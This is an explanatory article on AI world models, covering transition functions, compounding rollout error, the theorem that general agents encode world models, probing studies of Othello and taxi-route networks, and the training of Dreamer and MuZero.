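# World models as a route to general AI, and what explicit simulation changes for safety

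## What a world model is and how agents use one

A world model takes the current state of an environment and an agent's action, and predicts the state that will probably come next. A chess program that computes the position after each legal move contains a very simple world model, since the rules of chess determine the result. A kitchen robot's world model is harder to build because nobody can write down every rule by which cups slide, tip and break. Most current work therefore trains a neural network to make the predictions from data. The "world" can be small. Lrytas' *Artėja DI revoliucija* (2026), which relays explanations by the computer scientists Yunzhu Li and Manling Li, gives a warehouse, a room, a city street and a computer game as examples.

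Interest in world models has grown quickly. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded World Labs in 2024 to build 3D worlds with AI, and Yann LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. Both think that systems trained mainly on text lack an understanding of space, objects and consequences.

### The agent and its environment

Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup of water from a table to a shelf. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where the arm and the cup are, how fast each is moving, and how much water the cup holds. An *action* is a command to the motors, such as closing the gripper slightly or moving the hand two centimetres left. The *transition function* is the rule or probability distribution that gives the next state from the current state and the action. A *reward* is a number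 that measures progress on the task, such as +1 if the cup ends upright on the shelf and −5 if the water spills.

The robot never receives the state itself. It receives an *observation*, here a camera image and a reading from a force sensor in the wrist. If the cup is opaque, no image shows how full it is. This is *partial observability*, and the standard mathematical description of the whole loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes its core as two distributions:

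next state ~ p(s′ | s, a)

observation ~ p(o | s)

The agent's *policy* then chooses an action from the history of observations and actions, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. The history matters because the agent cannot tell the weight of the water from one image, but it can from the wrist sensor after a first small lift.

A world model estimates p(next state | state, action). It usually predicts a distribution over next states because the same action can have different results. If an agent pushes a cup five centimetres towards the edge of a table, the model might give a 90% chance that the cup slides, 8% that it tips over and 2% that it falls off.

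### Latent states, rollouts and compounding error

Since the true state is hidden, a learned model usually works with a *latent state* instead, a compressed description that an encoder network computes from the history. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes this latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state, and possibly also the next observation, the reward, a safety cost and whether the episode ends. What the latent state retains depends on the training objective. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that separates a safe action from a dangerous one. If the robot's reward depended only on the cup reaching the shelf, the encoder could drop the water's temperature without making the reward predictions worse, even though the temperature would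 matter to a person standing underneath.

One prediction may cover a tenth of a second, and moving a cup takes many predictions. To look further ahead, the system feeds the predicted state back into the model as the present state, adds the next action, and repeats. The sequence of predicted states is a *rollout*. The arm stays still during rollouts, so the system can simulate spilling the cup many times without spilling the real one.

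Mistakes in a rollout build on each other, though. If the model puts the cup a centimetre too far right at step 3, step 4 starts from the wrong place. This is *compounding error*, which Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, count among its persistent challenges. A simple formula gives the scale of the problem. Let p be the *one-step accuracy*, the share of single transitions that the model predicts correctly when it starts from the true previous state. The chance that a rollout of k steps contains no mistake is then

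p^k

With a one-step accuracy of p = 0.99, a model gets all of ten steps right 90% of the time, but all of a hundred steps only 37%. To get a hundred steps right 90% of the time, the model needs a one-step accuracy of about 99.9%.

The formula assumes that each step has the same chance p of being right, regardless of earlier steps. Real models can do better or worse than it predicts. They can do better if their errors cluster. Suppose a model makes no errors in rollouts with empty cups, gets 98% of steps right in rollouts with full ones, and meets the two equally often. Its one-step accuracy averages 99%, but it gets through a hundred steps without a mistake about 57% of the time, compared with the 37% that the formula gives. Models can do worse because a rollout may reach situations that were rare in the training data, where accuracy falls below the p measured on ordinary cases. The formula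 also counts every error as a failure, but many are harmless. An error of two millimetres at step 10 may still leave the cup upright on the shelf. So p^k gives a sense of scale but is a fairly poor forecast for any particular model.

### Planning, practice and testing

How much such errors matter depends on what the rollouts are for, and Wang and colleagues distinguish three modes of use.

In *planning with a model*, the system uses its predictions at the moment of action. A planner proposes candidate action sequences, and the world model generates a rollout for each. For example, the planner might compare a quick swing to the shelf with a slow lift. If the model predicts that the swing has an 85% chance of arriving upright and a 15% chance of a spill, its expected reward is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10. A slow lift with chances of 97% and 3% has an expected reward of 0.82, so the planner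 picks the slow lift. Many planners carry out only the first action, take a fresh observation and plan again, which engineers call model-predictive control. Replanning requires computation at every step, but it limits compounding error because each new rollout starts from a fresh observation.

*Learning from imagination* uses the model earlier, during training. The policy practises on rollouts instead of real attempts, and once trained it may never query the model again. The robot can therefore act quickly and breaks few cups while learning, but the policy keeps the model's errors. If the water in the model never spills at high speed, training will favour the quick swing, and when the robot acts there may be no predicted outcome for anyone to inspect.

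*Model-mediated evaluation* uses a world model's predictions to judge a system, while the system still chooses its own actions. An engineer who has bought a cup-moving policy could run it through ten thousand simulated rollouts and count the spills before using it on a real shelf. According to Wang and colleagues, the value of such a test depends on whether the evaluator is independent enough of the system and whether the simulated conditions cover those the system will meet. A policy trained inside the same world model could pass the test because of an error in the model that will make the policy fail in a real kitchen.

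### Explicit and implicit models

In the planning example the world model is *explicit*: a separate component that one can query on its own, by handing it a state and an action and reading off the prediction. A robot might lack one and still cope. A policy trained on many thousands of successful lifts may tilt a full cup less than an empty one, which suggests that its weights hold some knowledge of how water behaves. But it has no input for the question of what would follow if the hand moved twice as fast. Knowledge of this sort, stored in a policy or a language model with no separate simulator, is an *implicit* world model. (Whether every competent agent must contain one is a matter of formal argument.)

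Zhu shows how a single training objective could produce such knowledge in a language model. A joint distribution over observations and actions yields a policy, p(action | history); a forward model, p(next observation | history, action); and an inverse model, p(action | the observations before and after it). Ordinary text contains examples of all three. Recipes give the next step, accident reports describe the consequences of an action, and detective stories show someone inferring an action from its results. A network that learns to predict the next word in all these kinds of text gets some practice at each task.

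Researchers disagree about how good the resulting knowledge is. Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* that "the LLM already has a very good world model" which researchers do not really understand. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objects that nobody can identify where the network stores facts about a given person, or the procedure that updates them. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he argues that this defect makes the systems unreliable. Part of the disagreement arises because Kanazawa is talking about predictive knowledge, while Marcus wants structure that a person can find and correct.

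An explicit model may not satisfy Marcus either. A separate neural network will answer queries about cups, but the numbers in its latent state may not correspond to anything a person can read. A language model can also serve as an explicit model. If a planner calls it only to predict what follows an action in a described scene, it is a *text world simulator*, but its inner workings are still as opaque as before.

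### Simulators, digital twins and video generators

The terms "simulator" and "world model" overlap but differ in meaning. A simulator is any program that computes how a state changes over time, whether it uses physical equations, hand-written rules or a trained network. A physics engine that a planner queries about cups is both a simulator and a world model in the sense used here, although Wang and colleagues reserve "world model" for learned models. A model that predicts only a compact latent state is also a world model, but it offers no complete environment to explore. Trust in a physics engine can rest on stated conditions under which its equations hold, while trust in a learned simulator depends on its data and on how well it generalises from them.

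A digital twin represents one particular machine or process and stays synchronised with it. A twin of this robot arm would reflect the wear on its left gripper motor since last week. A world model may instead capture patterns that hold across many arms and cups.

The distinction between world models and video generators causes the most confusion. A plain video generator predicts how footage will continue without taking actions as input, which Zhu calls passive prediction. A generator trained on thousands of clips in which a hand reaches for a cup and lifts it will show the cup rising, but this doesn't help an agent choose between lifting the cup and pushing it. To learn the effects of actions, a model must be trained on recordings that pair footage with what the actor did. For a clip of someone opening a door, Lrytas explains, that means the motion of the hand, the angle of the handle and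 the force on it, and such recordings are much scarcer than ordinary video.

Things in generated footage can also change or vanish after they leave the frame. Scientific American's article describes a dog that runs behind a love seat and loses its collar, after which the love seat turns into a sofa. Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world* still counts video generators as rudimentary world models, arguing that coherent footage depends on simulating a coherent world. A generator that also accepts actions while it runs and shows their effects does meet the definition.

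### Where the idea came from, and how the term came loose

Mint traces the concept to a 1943 book by the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of the world in their heads and try out actions on it first. Around 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a control system with an added module that learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. He called this module the world model. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, from the same period, combined learning and planning in one loop. The agent used real experience to update both its behaviour and its model, then used simulated experience from the model to update its behaviour further. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea with modern neural networks that learned compressed representations of an environment from raw data. According to Zidan and colleagues, Ha and Schmidhuber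 showed that an agent could train entirely inside the simulation those networks generated.

Since then the term has spread well beyond this line of work. Zidan and colleagues distinguish a narrow meaning, a learned transition function plus a reward predictor, from a broad one, any general-purpose simulator that can support causal and counterfactual reasoning. People who build these systems also complain that the term is vague. In Associated Press' *All the world’s a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building ‘physical AI’* (2026), Fei-Fei Li counts "world model" among the "most overloaded terms in AI today", and LeCun says it is turning into a buzzword. He defines a world model as something that lets an agent predict the consequences of its actions, which is close to the definition given above.

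Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, goes further, complaining that "world model" has come to stand for everything that present AI systems lack. She worries that the field will use the term to label every gap between them and general intelligence. Her comments appear in a *New Scientist* feature, *Could a new approach to AI finally deliver artificial general intelligence?*, which 蒋 (2026) summarizes in Chinese in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*. The summary ends with a remark by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum that MIT News attributes to an interview with *New Scientist*'s Daniel Cossins.

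Mitchell (2023), in *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, argued that AI systems seem to lack the rich internal models people use to predict the results of actions and imagine how things might have gone otherwise. She does not oppose the idea of world models, but she is concerned that nobody has settled which parts of the world such a model must capture, or whether capturing them would produce the general competence people hope for.

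### What is at stake

The narrow definition lets us ask whether world models are a route to general intelligence. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes LeCun as saying "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", but finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. Advocates also disagree about how much a world model would achieve. According to 蒋, LeCun considers it one essential component among several, whereas Danijar Hafner, who led Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 project, thinks a system that could represent the rules by which the world works would already be very close to general intelligence.

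A second question is how accurate the models are, over how many steps and in which environments, since a planner's choices depend on the accuracy of the rollouts it compares. The third is what world models change for safety. Quanta Magazine reports that LeCun, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute believe world models are essential for AI that is safe as well as smart. An explicit model lets people examine a predicted outcome before the arm moves, but Wang and colleagues warn that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

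"General intelligence" here means the ability to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", as Hassabis describes it in Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025). This definition is vague at the edges, and some researchers reject the concept, but it does exclude a system that moves cups perfectly and can do nothing else. The definition does not require a body, so a failure to fold laundry counts against a system only to the extent that it comes from mispredicting the cloth rather than from the motors.

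## Whether general competence already implies a world model

If an agent could act well without predicting anything, there would be less reason to build world models. In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that such agents are possible because the world is its own best model. He proposed that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perceiving and acting, with no explicit representation of the environment. A robot built this way could carry a cup of water by reading its wrist sensor many times a second and levelling its hand whenever the force shifted, without predicting how the water will slosh. As *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes, Brooks's objection to explicit representations leaves open whether successful agents rely on implicit ones.

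Engineers call an agent *model-free* if it learns what to do directly from experience, without a separate predictor. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) concede that the success of model-free agents across many tasks has largely supported Brooks's view. But they prove that any agent that is general enough has learned a predictive model of its environment anyway.

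### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities stay fixed over time, the agent observes the full state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to bring about a particular state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Several of these in a fixed order make a sequential goal, whose *depth*, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can join sequences with "or", as in Richens and colleagues' example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of steps, each with the right result, or find an engineer and report the fault.

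The agent is a deterministic policy that takes the history and a goal and returns an action. Its competence is measured by a failure rate δ, defined relative to the best possible agent:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

This must hold for every goal up to depth n. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or architecture, or about whether its preferences are rational.

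### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Suppose an engineer wants to know the probability that a full cup tips over when a robot pushes it. She can't see inside the robot, but she can give it goals and watch what it does. She tells it to push the cup ten times, standing it up again whenever it falls. The robot succeeds if it raises its left hand first and the cup then tips at most k times, or if it raises its right hand first and the cup then tips more than k times. Raising a hand commits the robot to one of these outcomes, so a competent robot will pick the more likely one.

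If P is 0.3, then at k = 2 the chance of more than two tips is 62%, so the robot raises its right hand. At k = 3 the chance of at most three tips is 65%, so it raises its left. The engineer sees the robot switch hands at three tips out of ten and concludes that P is near 0.3. She only needs to see which hand it raises first, so she never has to watch the pushes. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives her an estimate of the whole transition function.

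A failure rate above zero makes the switching point less precise. With δ = 0.1, the robot may choose the worse branch only if that branch's chance is at least 90% of the better one's. Since the two chances add up to one, this can happen only when the better branch's chance is below about 53%. The engineer can make her estimate more precise by asking for more pushes, because the proportion of tips varies less over a thousand pushes than over ten.

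Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ obtained from such queries satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With δ = 0.1, the formula gives these limits:

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 1001 | 0.024 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 1001 | 0.005 |

An agent that often fails can still determine transition probabilities accurately if the goals it achieves are long enough. For example, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) on goals of depth 1001 still determines the probability of a 50% transition to within 0.071.

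For rare transitions, the permitted error can be larger than the probability itself. At P = 0.01 and n = 101, for example, an estimate of zero satisfies the theorem. Richens and colleagues say that agents that are suboptimal, or competent only over limited horizons, need not learn some low-probability transitions at all. The permitted error falls below P only when n is greater than roughly 2/(P(1 − δ)), which is about 220 sub-goals for a one-in-a-hundred event and about 2.2 million for a one-in-a-million event.

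This gap is serious if the rare event is a disaster. Suppose a certain movement starts a fire once in a hundred times and a fire has a reward of −1,000, so the true expected loss is 10. A model within the error limit at n = 101 could put the loss anywhere from 0 to about 25, and a planner using the lowest figure would act as if the movement had no risk of fire. An agent can therefore pass a demanding test of general competence with no usable estimate of the accidents that people care about most.

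The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover irreversible accidents, however common they are. For example, a robot can't restore a burned-down building the way it can stand a tipped cup back up.

### Agents that escape the conclusion

An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need a world model. Richens and colleagues consider a *myopic* agent, which is optimal for every goal that must come true directly after its first action. They prove that one cannot infer anything about the size of any transition probability from this agent's choices. Their proof constructs a myopic agent whose policy is optimal whatever value the probability takes. Such an agent only needs to know which action gives the best chance of success, not whether that chance is 90% or 2%.

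Brooks's position therefore still holds for agents that react to the present moment, and partly for narrow ones. Policies that are optimal for a single reward function, which the paper on mutual information studies, do not contain full information about the environment. A robot that only carries cups to one shelf need not model what happens when someone pushes a cup off a table.

Richens and colleagues also tested the extraction on agents that violate the theorem's assumptions. They trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using varying amounts of experience gathered by acting at random. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their mean error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the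 agents could handle. This is encouraging because no real agent is competent at everything. However, a 20-state environment is tiny, and a low average error can hide large errors on a few transitions.

### How far the result stretches

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question the requirement of uniform competence. Richens and colleagues infer from their formula that, for any failure rate below 1, a large enough goal depth n gives a model as accurate as one likes. Lu and colleagues prove that, for any such rate, there is a deep enough goal on which a suboptimal agent does worse than the rate allows, at least if the agent is deterministic and acts only on the current state.

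As a rough calculation, suppose an agent does 99% as well as the best possible agent at each sub-goal, and that these shortfalls multiply. At depth 101, its relative success is about 36%, and the error limit for a transition with 50% probability is 0.12. At depth 1001, its relative success is about 0.004%, and the limit exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. The guarantee is tightest at a depth of about 100 and weakens beyond that because the shortfalls compound, just as compounding errors make long rollouts unreliable.

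Lu and colleagues propose certifying transitions one at a time instead. If an agent performs well on goals that isolate a single transition, its choices determine that transition more tightly than the original theorem requires. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101 the limit is about 0.037, half the earlier figure. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent consistently took near-optimal routes to unlock the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it often got stuck in loops. (These agents planned with an explicit model estimated from random walks, so the experiment tests the certificates and cannot show whether a model arises in an agent that lacks one.)

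However, certification needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it from a simulator or logged data. Lu and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone isn't enough outside the region where the agent is competent. For an agent that performs badly, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour counts as competent. An engineer who assumed that the agent was competent would recover the false model.

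The theorem assumes full observation, which excludes nearly every real setting. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows policies that choose at random. The new version requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin at every either-or query can achieve a failure rate of one half while revealing nothing. Below that threshold, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For deterministic agents, the paper also replaces the complicated queries with goals that have only two alternatives, and the error then falls faster, at a rate of log n/n.

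Cifuentes calls his result for partial observability somewhat counterintuitive. It holds even if every state looks identical to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. After the first move, the best policy for these goals acts mostly at random, so the agent's only skill is judging which branch of a goal random movement is more likely to satisfy. If the goals are instead stated in terms of what the agent observes, the agent need not know the underlying environment, and the theorem fails. People usually judge a robot by what they and it can observe, so this exception covers many cases of practical interest.

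*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches a weaker but more believable conclusion for hidden states. It assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of bets about future observations. Suppose two histories end with the same image of the opaque cup, which is full in one and empty in the other. If a sharp tilt will probably spill water in one case and probably won't in the other, an agent that stores both histories as the same internal state must bet wrongly on at least one of them. Low average losses therefore require memory and some predictive state. They do not in general determine the transition function, and even perfect bets at even odds show only whether a probability is above or below 50%. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi adds bets against lotteries with a range of known odds.

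He also points out a limit to this causal knowledge. Someone could know the exact probability that a cup tips when pushed, and the exact probability that it tips when lifted, and still not know whether a cup that just tipped when pushed would have stayed upright if lifted. A person investigating an accident usually wants to answer this kind of question, and an agent that is competent at reaching goals may still be unable to.

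### A model is needed, but nobody has to build it

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that this removes a key motivation for model-free methods. The first claim holds if it means that any agent competent enough in their sense must encode the transition probabilities in its policy. The second is less secure, because a designer may prefer model-free training to avoid specifying a world model, and the theorem suggests that training for broad competence would produce the necessary knowledge anyway. That knowledge would be at least as hard to learn as an accurate model, but it would not have to be stored in a separate component.

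The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses a model when it acts. An agent could be an enormous table that lists the right action for every history and goal. If the table is good enough, the engineer can recover the transition probabilities by running her queries on it, even though nothing in the table predicts anything. Richens and colleagues accept this. They claim that the policy encodes a model, but they don't claim that the agent plans with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise notes that an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt on causal models leaves open how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally.

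The theorem supports LeCun's view that advanced agents need world models, but it gives little support to the claim that someone must build an explicit one. The case for an explicit model has to rest on other advantages, such as learning from less data, planning for new tasks, or letting people inspect a prediction before the agent acts.

Richens and colleagues see extraction as a way to get some of the safety benefits of an explicit world model without building one in. Several safety proposals require an accurate model of the environment to check an agent's plans, but model-free agents may become capable in environments that people cannot model. The theorem guarantees that a model can be extracted from such an agent, and that the model improves as the agent gets better at long tasks. Problems such as reward hacking, where an agent finds unintended ways to score well, are also most serious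 on long tasks.

Extracting a world model this way is difficult in practice. The number of queries grows with the number of transitions. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, which would take 200,000 queries at a hundred each. A system described by 100 on-off variables has about 10³⁰ states, too many to query one by one. An engineer must also establish that the agent meets the required failure rate, which depends on how well the best possible agent would do. Near the switching point even a perfect agent succeeds only about half the time, so an agent with a 50% success rate could have excellent judgement or no judgement at all. The engineer can't easily tell which without an independent model of the environment.

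Richens and colleagues assume a known list of states, but *Math for AI safety* raises the question of whose variables an extracted model is expressed in. If they are the agent's own, the model may be as hard to read as any learned latent state. I think extraction is promising for small, well-specified systems, but a distant hope for the systems that people most want to check.

### What probes find inside sequence models

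The theorem concerns agents with goals, while a language model learns to predict the next word, so testing Kanazawa's claim that language models contain good world models, which Marcus doubts, requires other evidence. Researchers look for it in a network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gives a common standard. A relevant property of the world must be recoverable from the activations, and the activations that carry it must causally contribute to the model's predictions.

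The best-known early test used the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without showing it a board or the rules. The network had eight layers, a vocabulary of 60 playable squares, and the sole task of predicting a valid next move (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*). Othello suits this test because one move can flip many discs, so a list of moves does not directly show which colour occupies a square. Li and colleagues found that the network's activations represented the state of the board and that this representation causally affected its predictions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models and reported up to 99% accuracy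 in matching learned features to the board without labelled examples.

These results show that next-move prediction can produce a representation of the present state, which is only part of a world model in the sense used here. Such a representation can also be unreliable. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an adversary that plays legal chess moves chosen to lead a network into an illegal one. This worked on networks trained with a range of datasets and methods.

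### Taxis and planets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues raised a similar doubt using New York taxi rides. They trained GPT-2-type networks on routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns. The routes were shortest paths, shortest paths with noise, or random walks. The most accurate network, trained on random walks, produced a legal turn 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its outputs looked little like Manhattan. The network's performance also fell sharply when they forced the taxi off its chosen route for three quarters of its moves.

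A follow-up paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), studied a network that predicts the orbits of planets. Its *inductive bias probe* gives a trained network a small amount of data on a new task and examines how the network extrapolates. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should extrapolate in ways that depend on the force on each planet. The network in the study, which was of GPT-2 scale and had trained on 20 billion tokens, predicted orbits very accurately, but its internal representations still did not encode the law of gravitation.

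Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of this failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001, and it did so only roughly. The best linear prediction of position from its codes had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without a reliable distance from the sun, a network cannot compute a force that depends on that distance.

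Liu and colleagues then supplied continuous coordinates and added noise during training to limit compounding error. The network learned to fit an ellipse to the planet's earlier positions and extend the curve, as Kepler might have done. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of force, as in Newton's account. Both networks can predict a familiar orbit well, but the difference would matter if another planet passed close by, because a rule for extending ellipses doesn't cover the effect of a new force. The kind of world model a network learns therefore depends on fairly small design choices as well as the amount of data.

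### How good prediction and an incoherent map can coexist

Suppose two intersections in Manhattan both allow a taxi to turn north or east. A network that confuses them will still predict a legal next turn, so its one-step accuracy does not drop. The mistake shows up only later, when the taxi reaches a street that exists on one route but not the other. A test of single turns therefore measures how well a network predicts legal moves, but only weakly measures how well it tracks the taxi's location.

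In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk taxi network and reached a more favourable conclusion than the original study. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. They also edited the activations to encode a position next to the taxi's destination. In 200 such scenes, the network chose the turn that suited the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

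The model represented the streets well, but less completely. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection and a move, the model's response was strongest for the correct next intersection on 77% of streets. A separate probe recovered the correct next intersection in 89% of cases. These figures come closest to measuring a transition function, and both are well below the figure for position.

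The failures arose mostly because the network lost track of its position. It stores 4,516 intersections as overlapping patterns in a small part of its activations, so when the signal for the true position is weak, a wrong intersection can dominate. Intersections with the same legal moves have similar patterns, so most of these errors are harmless and the network recovers. But the rides used to reconstruct the map were much harder than those in training, with endpoints a median of 32 moves apart instead of 9. The network made an illegal move on 8.5% of these rides, and a reconstruction based on outputs turns each illegal move into a street that does not exist.

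Strengthening the correct position signal raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on forced detours rose from 63% to 72%, so more than a quarter still failed. The original criticism is also stronger for networks trained on purposeful routes. In a network of the same size trained on noisy shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 17% of intersections, and the network completed 0.2% of detours. Networks learned the map far better from random routes than from efficient ones, presumably because efficient routes leave out most wrong turns and the streets beyond them.

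All of these are small networks that each cover one subject, and the taxi world has a fixed list of places and no chance events. Work on general language models is starting to use similar methods. In the few-shot study, researchers assign the names of fruits to the points of a graph and show a language model a list of fruits produced by a random walk along its connections. The model has to infer the graph from the list and then do a different task on it. Beckmann and colleagues cite related work by Lepori and colleagues, which found that language models can form a representation of this kind of structure but sometimes fail to use it. According to the few-shot study, worked examples help models use it. A language model that fails at a planning task may therefore already encode the structure it needs, and a test of its answers alone would not reveal this.

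## Agents trained inside a learned simulation

The Othello and taxi networks learned about the world as a by-product of predicting the next move. Dreamer, a series of agents whose lead developer is Danijar Hafner, is designed to learn an explicit world model and train its policy inside that model.

### How Dreamer learns

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. It has three neural networks: the world model, a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state, and an *actor*, which is the policy. If DreamerV3 controlled the cup-moving robot, its training would repeat these steps:

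1. The robot acts, and the system stores the camera images, actions and rewards.
2. An encoder turns each image into a short code. This code and a running memory of earlier codes and actions form the latent state.
3. The world model learns to predict the next code from the memory, before it receives the next image. It also learns to predict the reward and whether the attempt continues, and to reconstruct the image from the latent state.
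4. Starting from stored moments, the actor chooses actions and the world model predicts what follows, for 16 steps. These rollouts consist of latent states, so the system doesn't have to generate any images.
5. The critic learns to predict the total reward, or *return*, and the actor learns to choose actions that increase it.
6. The robot acts with the improved actor, and the new recordings help to correct the world model.

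The world model minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

total loss = prediction loss + dynamics loss + 0.1 × representation loss

prediction loss = −log p(image | state) − log p(reward | state) − log p(continues | state)

dynamics loss = max(1, KL(encoder's code ‖ predicted code))

The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The representation loss has the same formula as the dynamics loss, but it adjusts the encoder instead of the predictor, which makes the codes easier to predict. Its weight is small because an encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same code. As a further safeguard, neither loss has any effect when the divergence is below 1.

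The critic's training target combines the predicted rewards r with the critic's own estimate v of what comes later:

R(t) = r(t) + γ c(t) [ (1 − λ) v(t) + λ R(t+1) ]

Here c is 1 while the attempt continues and 0 once it ends, γ = 0.997 makes later rewards count slightly less, and λ sets how far the target relies on the rollout instead of the critic. The actor minimises

actor loss = −Σ [ (R − v) / max(1, S) × log π(a | s) + η × entropy ]

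so an action becomes more likely if its imagined return R exceeded the critic's estimate v. S is the usual spread of returns, and the entropy term keeps the actor trying varied actions.

Short rollouts limit compounding error. If the model predicts each step with 99% accuracy, about 85% of 16-step rollouts contain no mistake. But if a task gives the same reward at every step, the first 16 steps account for only about 5% of the long-run return, and the critic must estimate the rest. Such an agent therefore depends on the critic's estimates of the distant future at least as much as on the simulation.

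### What MuZero leaves out

DeepMind's MuZero also learns a world model, but it isn't trained to reconstruct its observations. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the model as three functions. The first turns observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and returns a reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and returns a policy (which moves look promising) and a value (how well the agent will probably do from that state).

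Before each real move, MuZero runs a tree search through these hidden states, with 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari. The policy suggests branches to explore, and the values show which ones are worth extending. In training, the system follows five real actions from a recorded game and compares its predictions with what happened and what the search recommended:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + a small penalty on large network weights

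This loss does not require the hidden state to resemble the screen or the board. This standard, called *value equivalence*, only requires a model to give the right values. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), fewer models meet the standard as one adds policies and value functions, until only the true dynamics remain. Similarly, under Richens and colleagues' theorem, an agent that must achieve more goals has to know more about its environment.

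But a value-equivalent model trained on only one task can omit a great deal, including facts that matter for safety, as Wang and colleagues warn. If MuZero controlled the cup-moving robot, its training would not encourage it to represent a cat asleep on the floor. Dreamer's reconstruction loss would encourage it to represent the cat, and its decoder can turn a predicted state into a picture that a person can inspect. However, a hairline crack in the cup covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the loss.

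MuZero's model is also most accurate near the agent's usual behaviour. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the model generalises poorly to policies it has not seen, but that MuZero's own policy steers the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. This steering helps MuZero win games, but it would not help a safety inspector who wanted to use the model to predict the result of an unusual action.

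### Results before 2025

MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system, at Go, chess and shogi without receiving the rules, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with a perfect one, even when searches lasted up to ten seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds in training. In Atari, extra search helped much less, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest the model may have been less accurate there.

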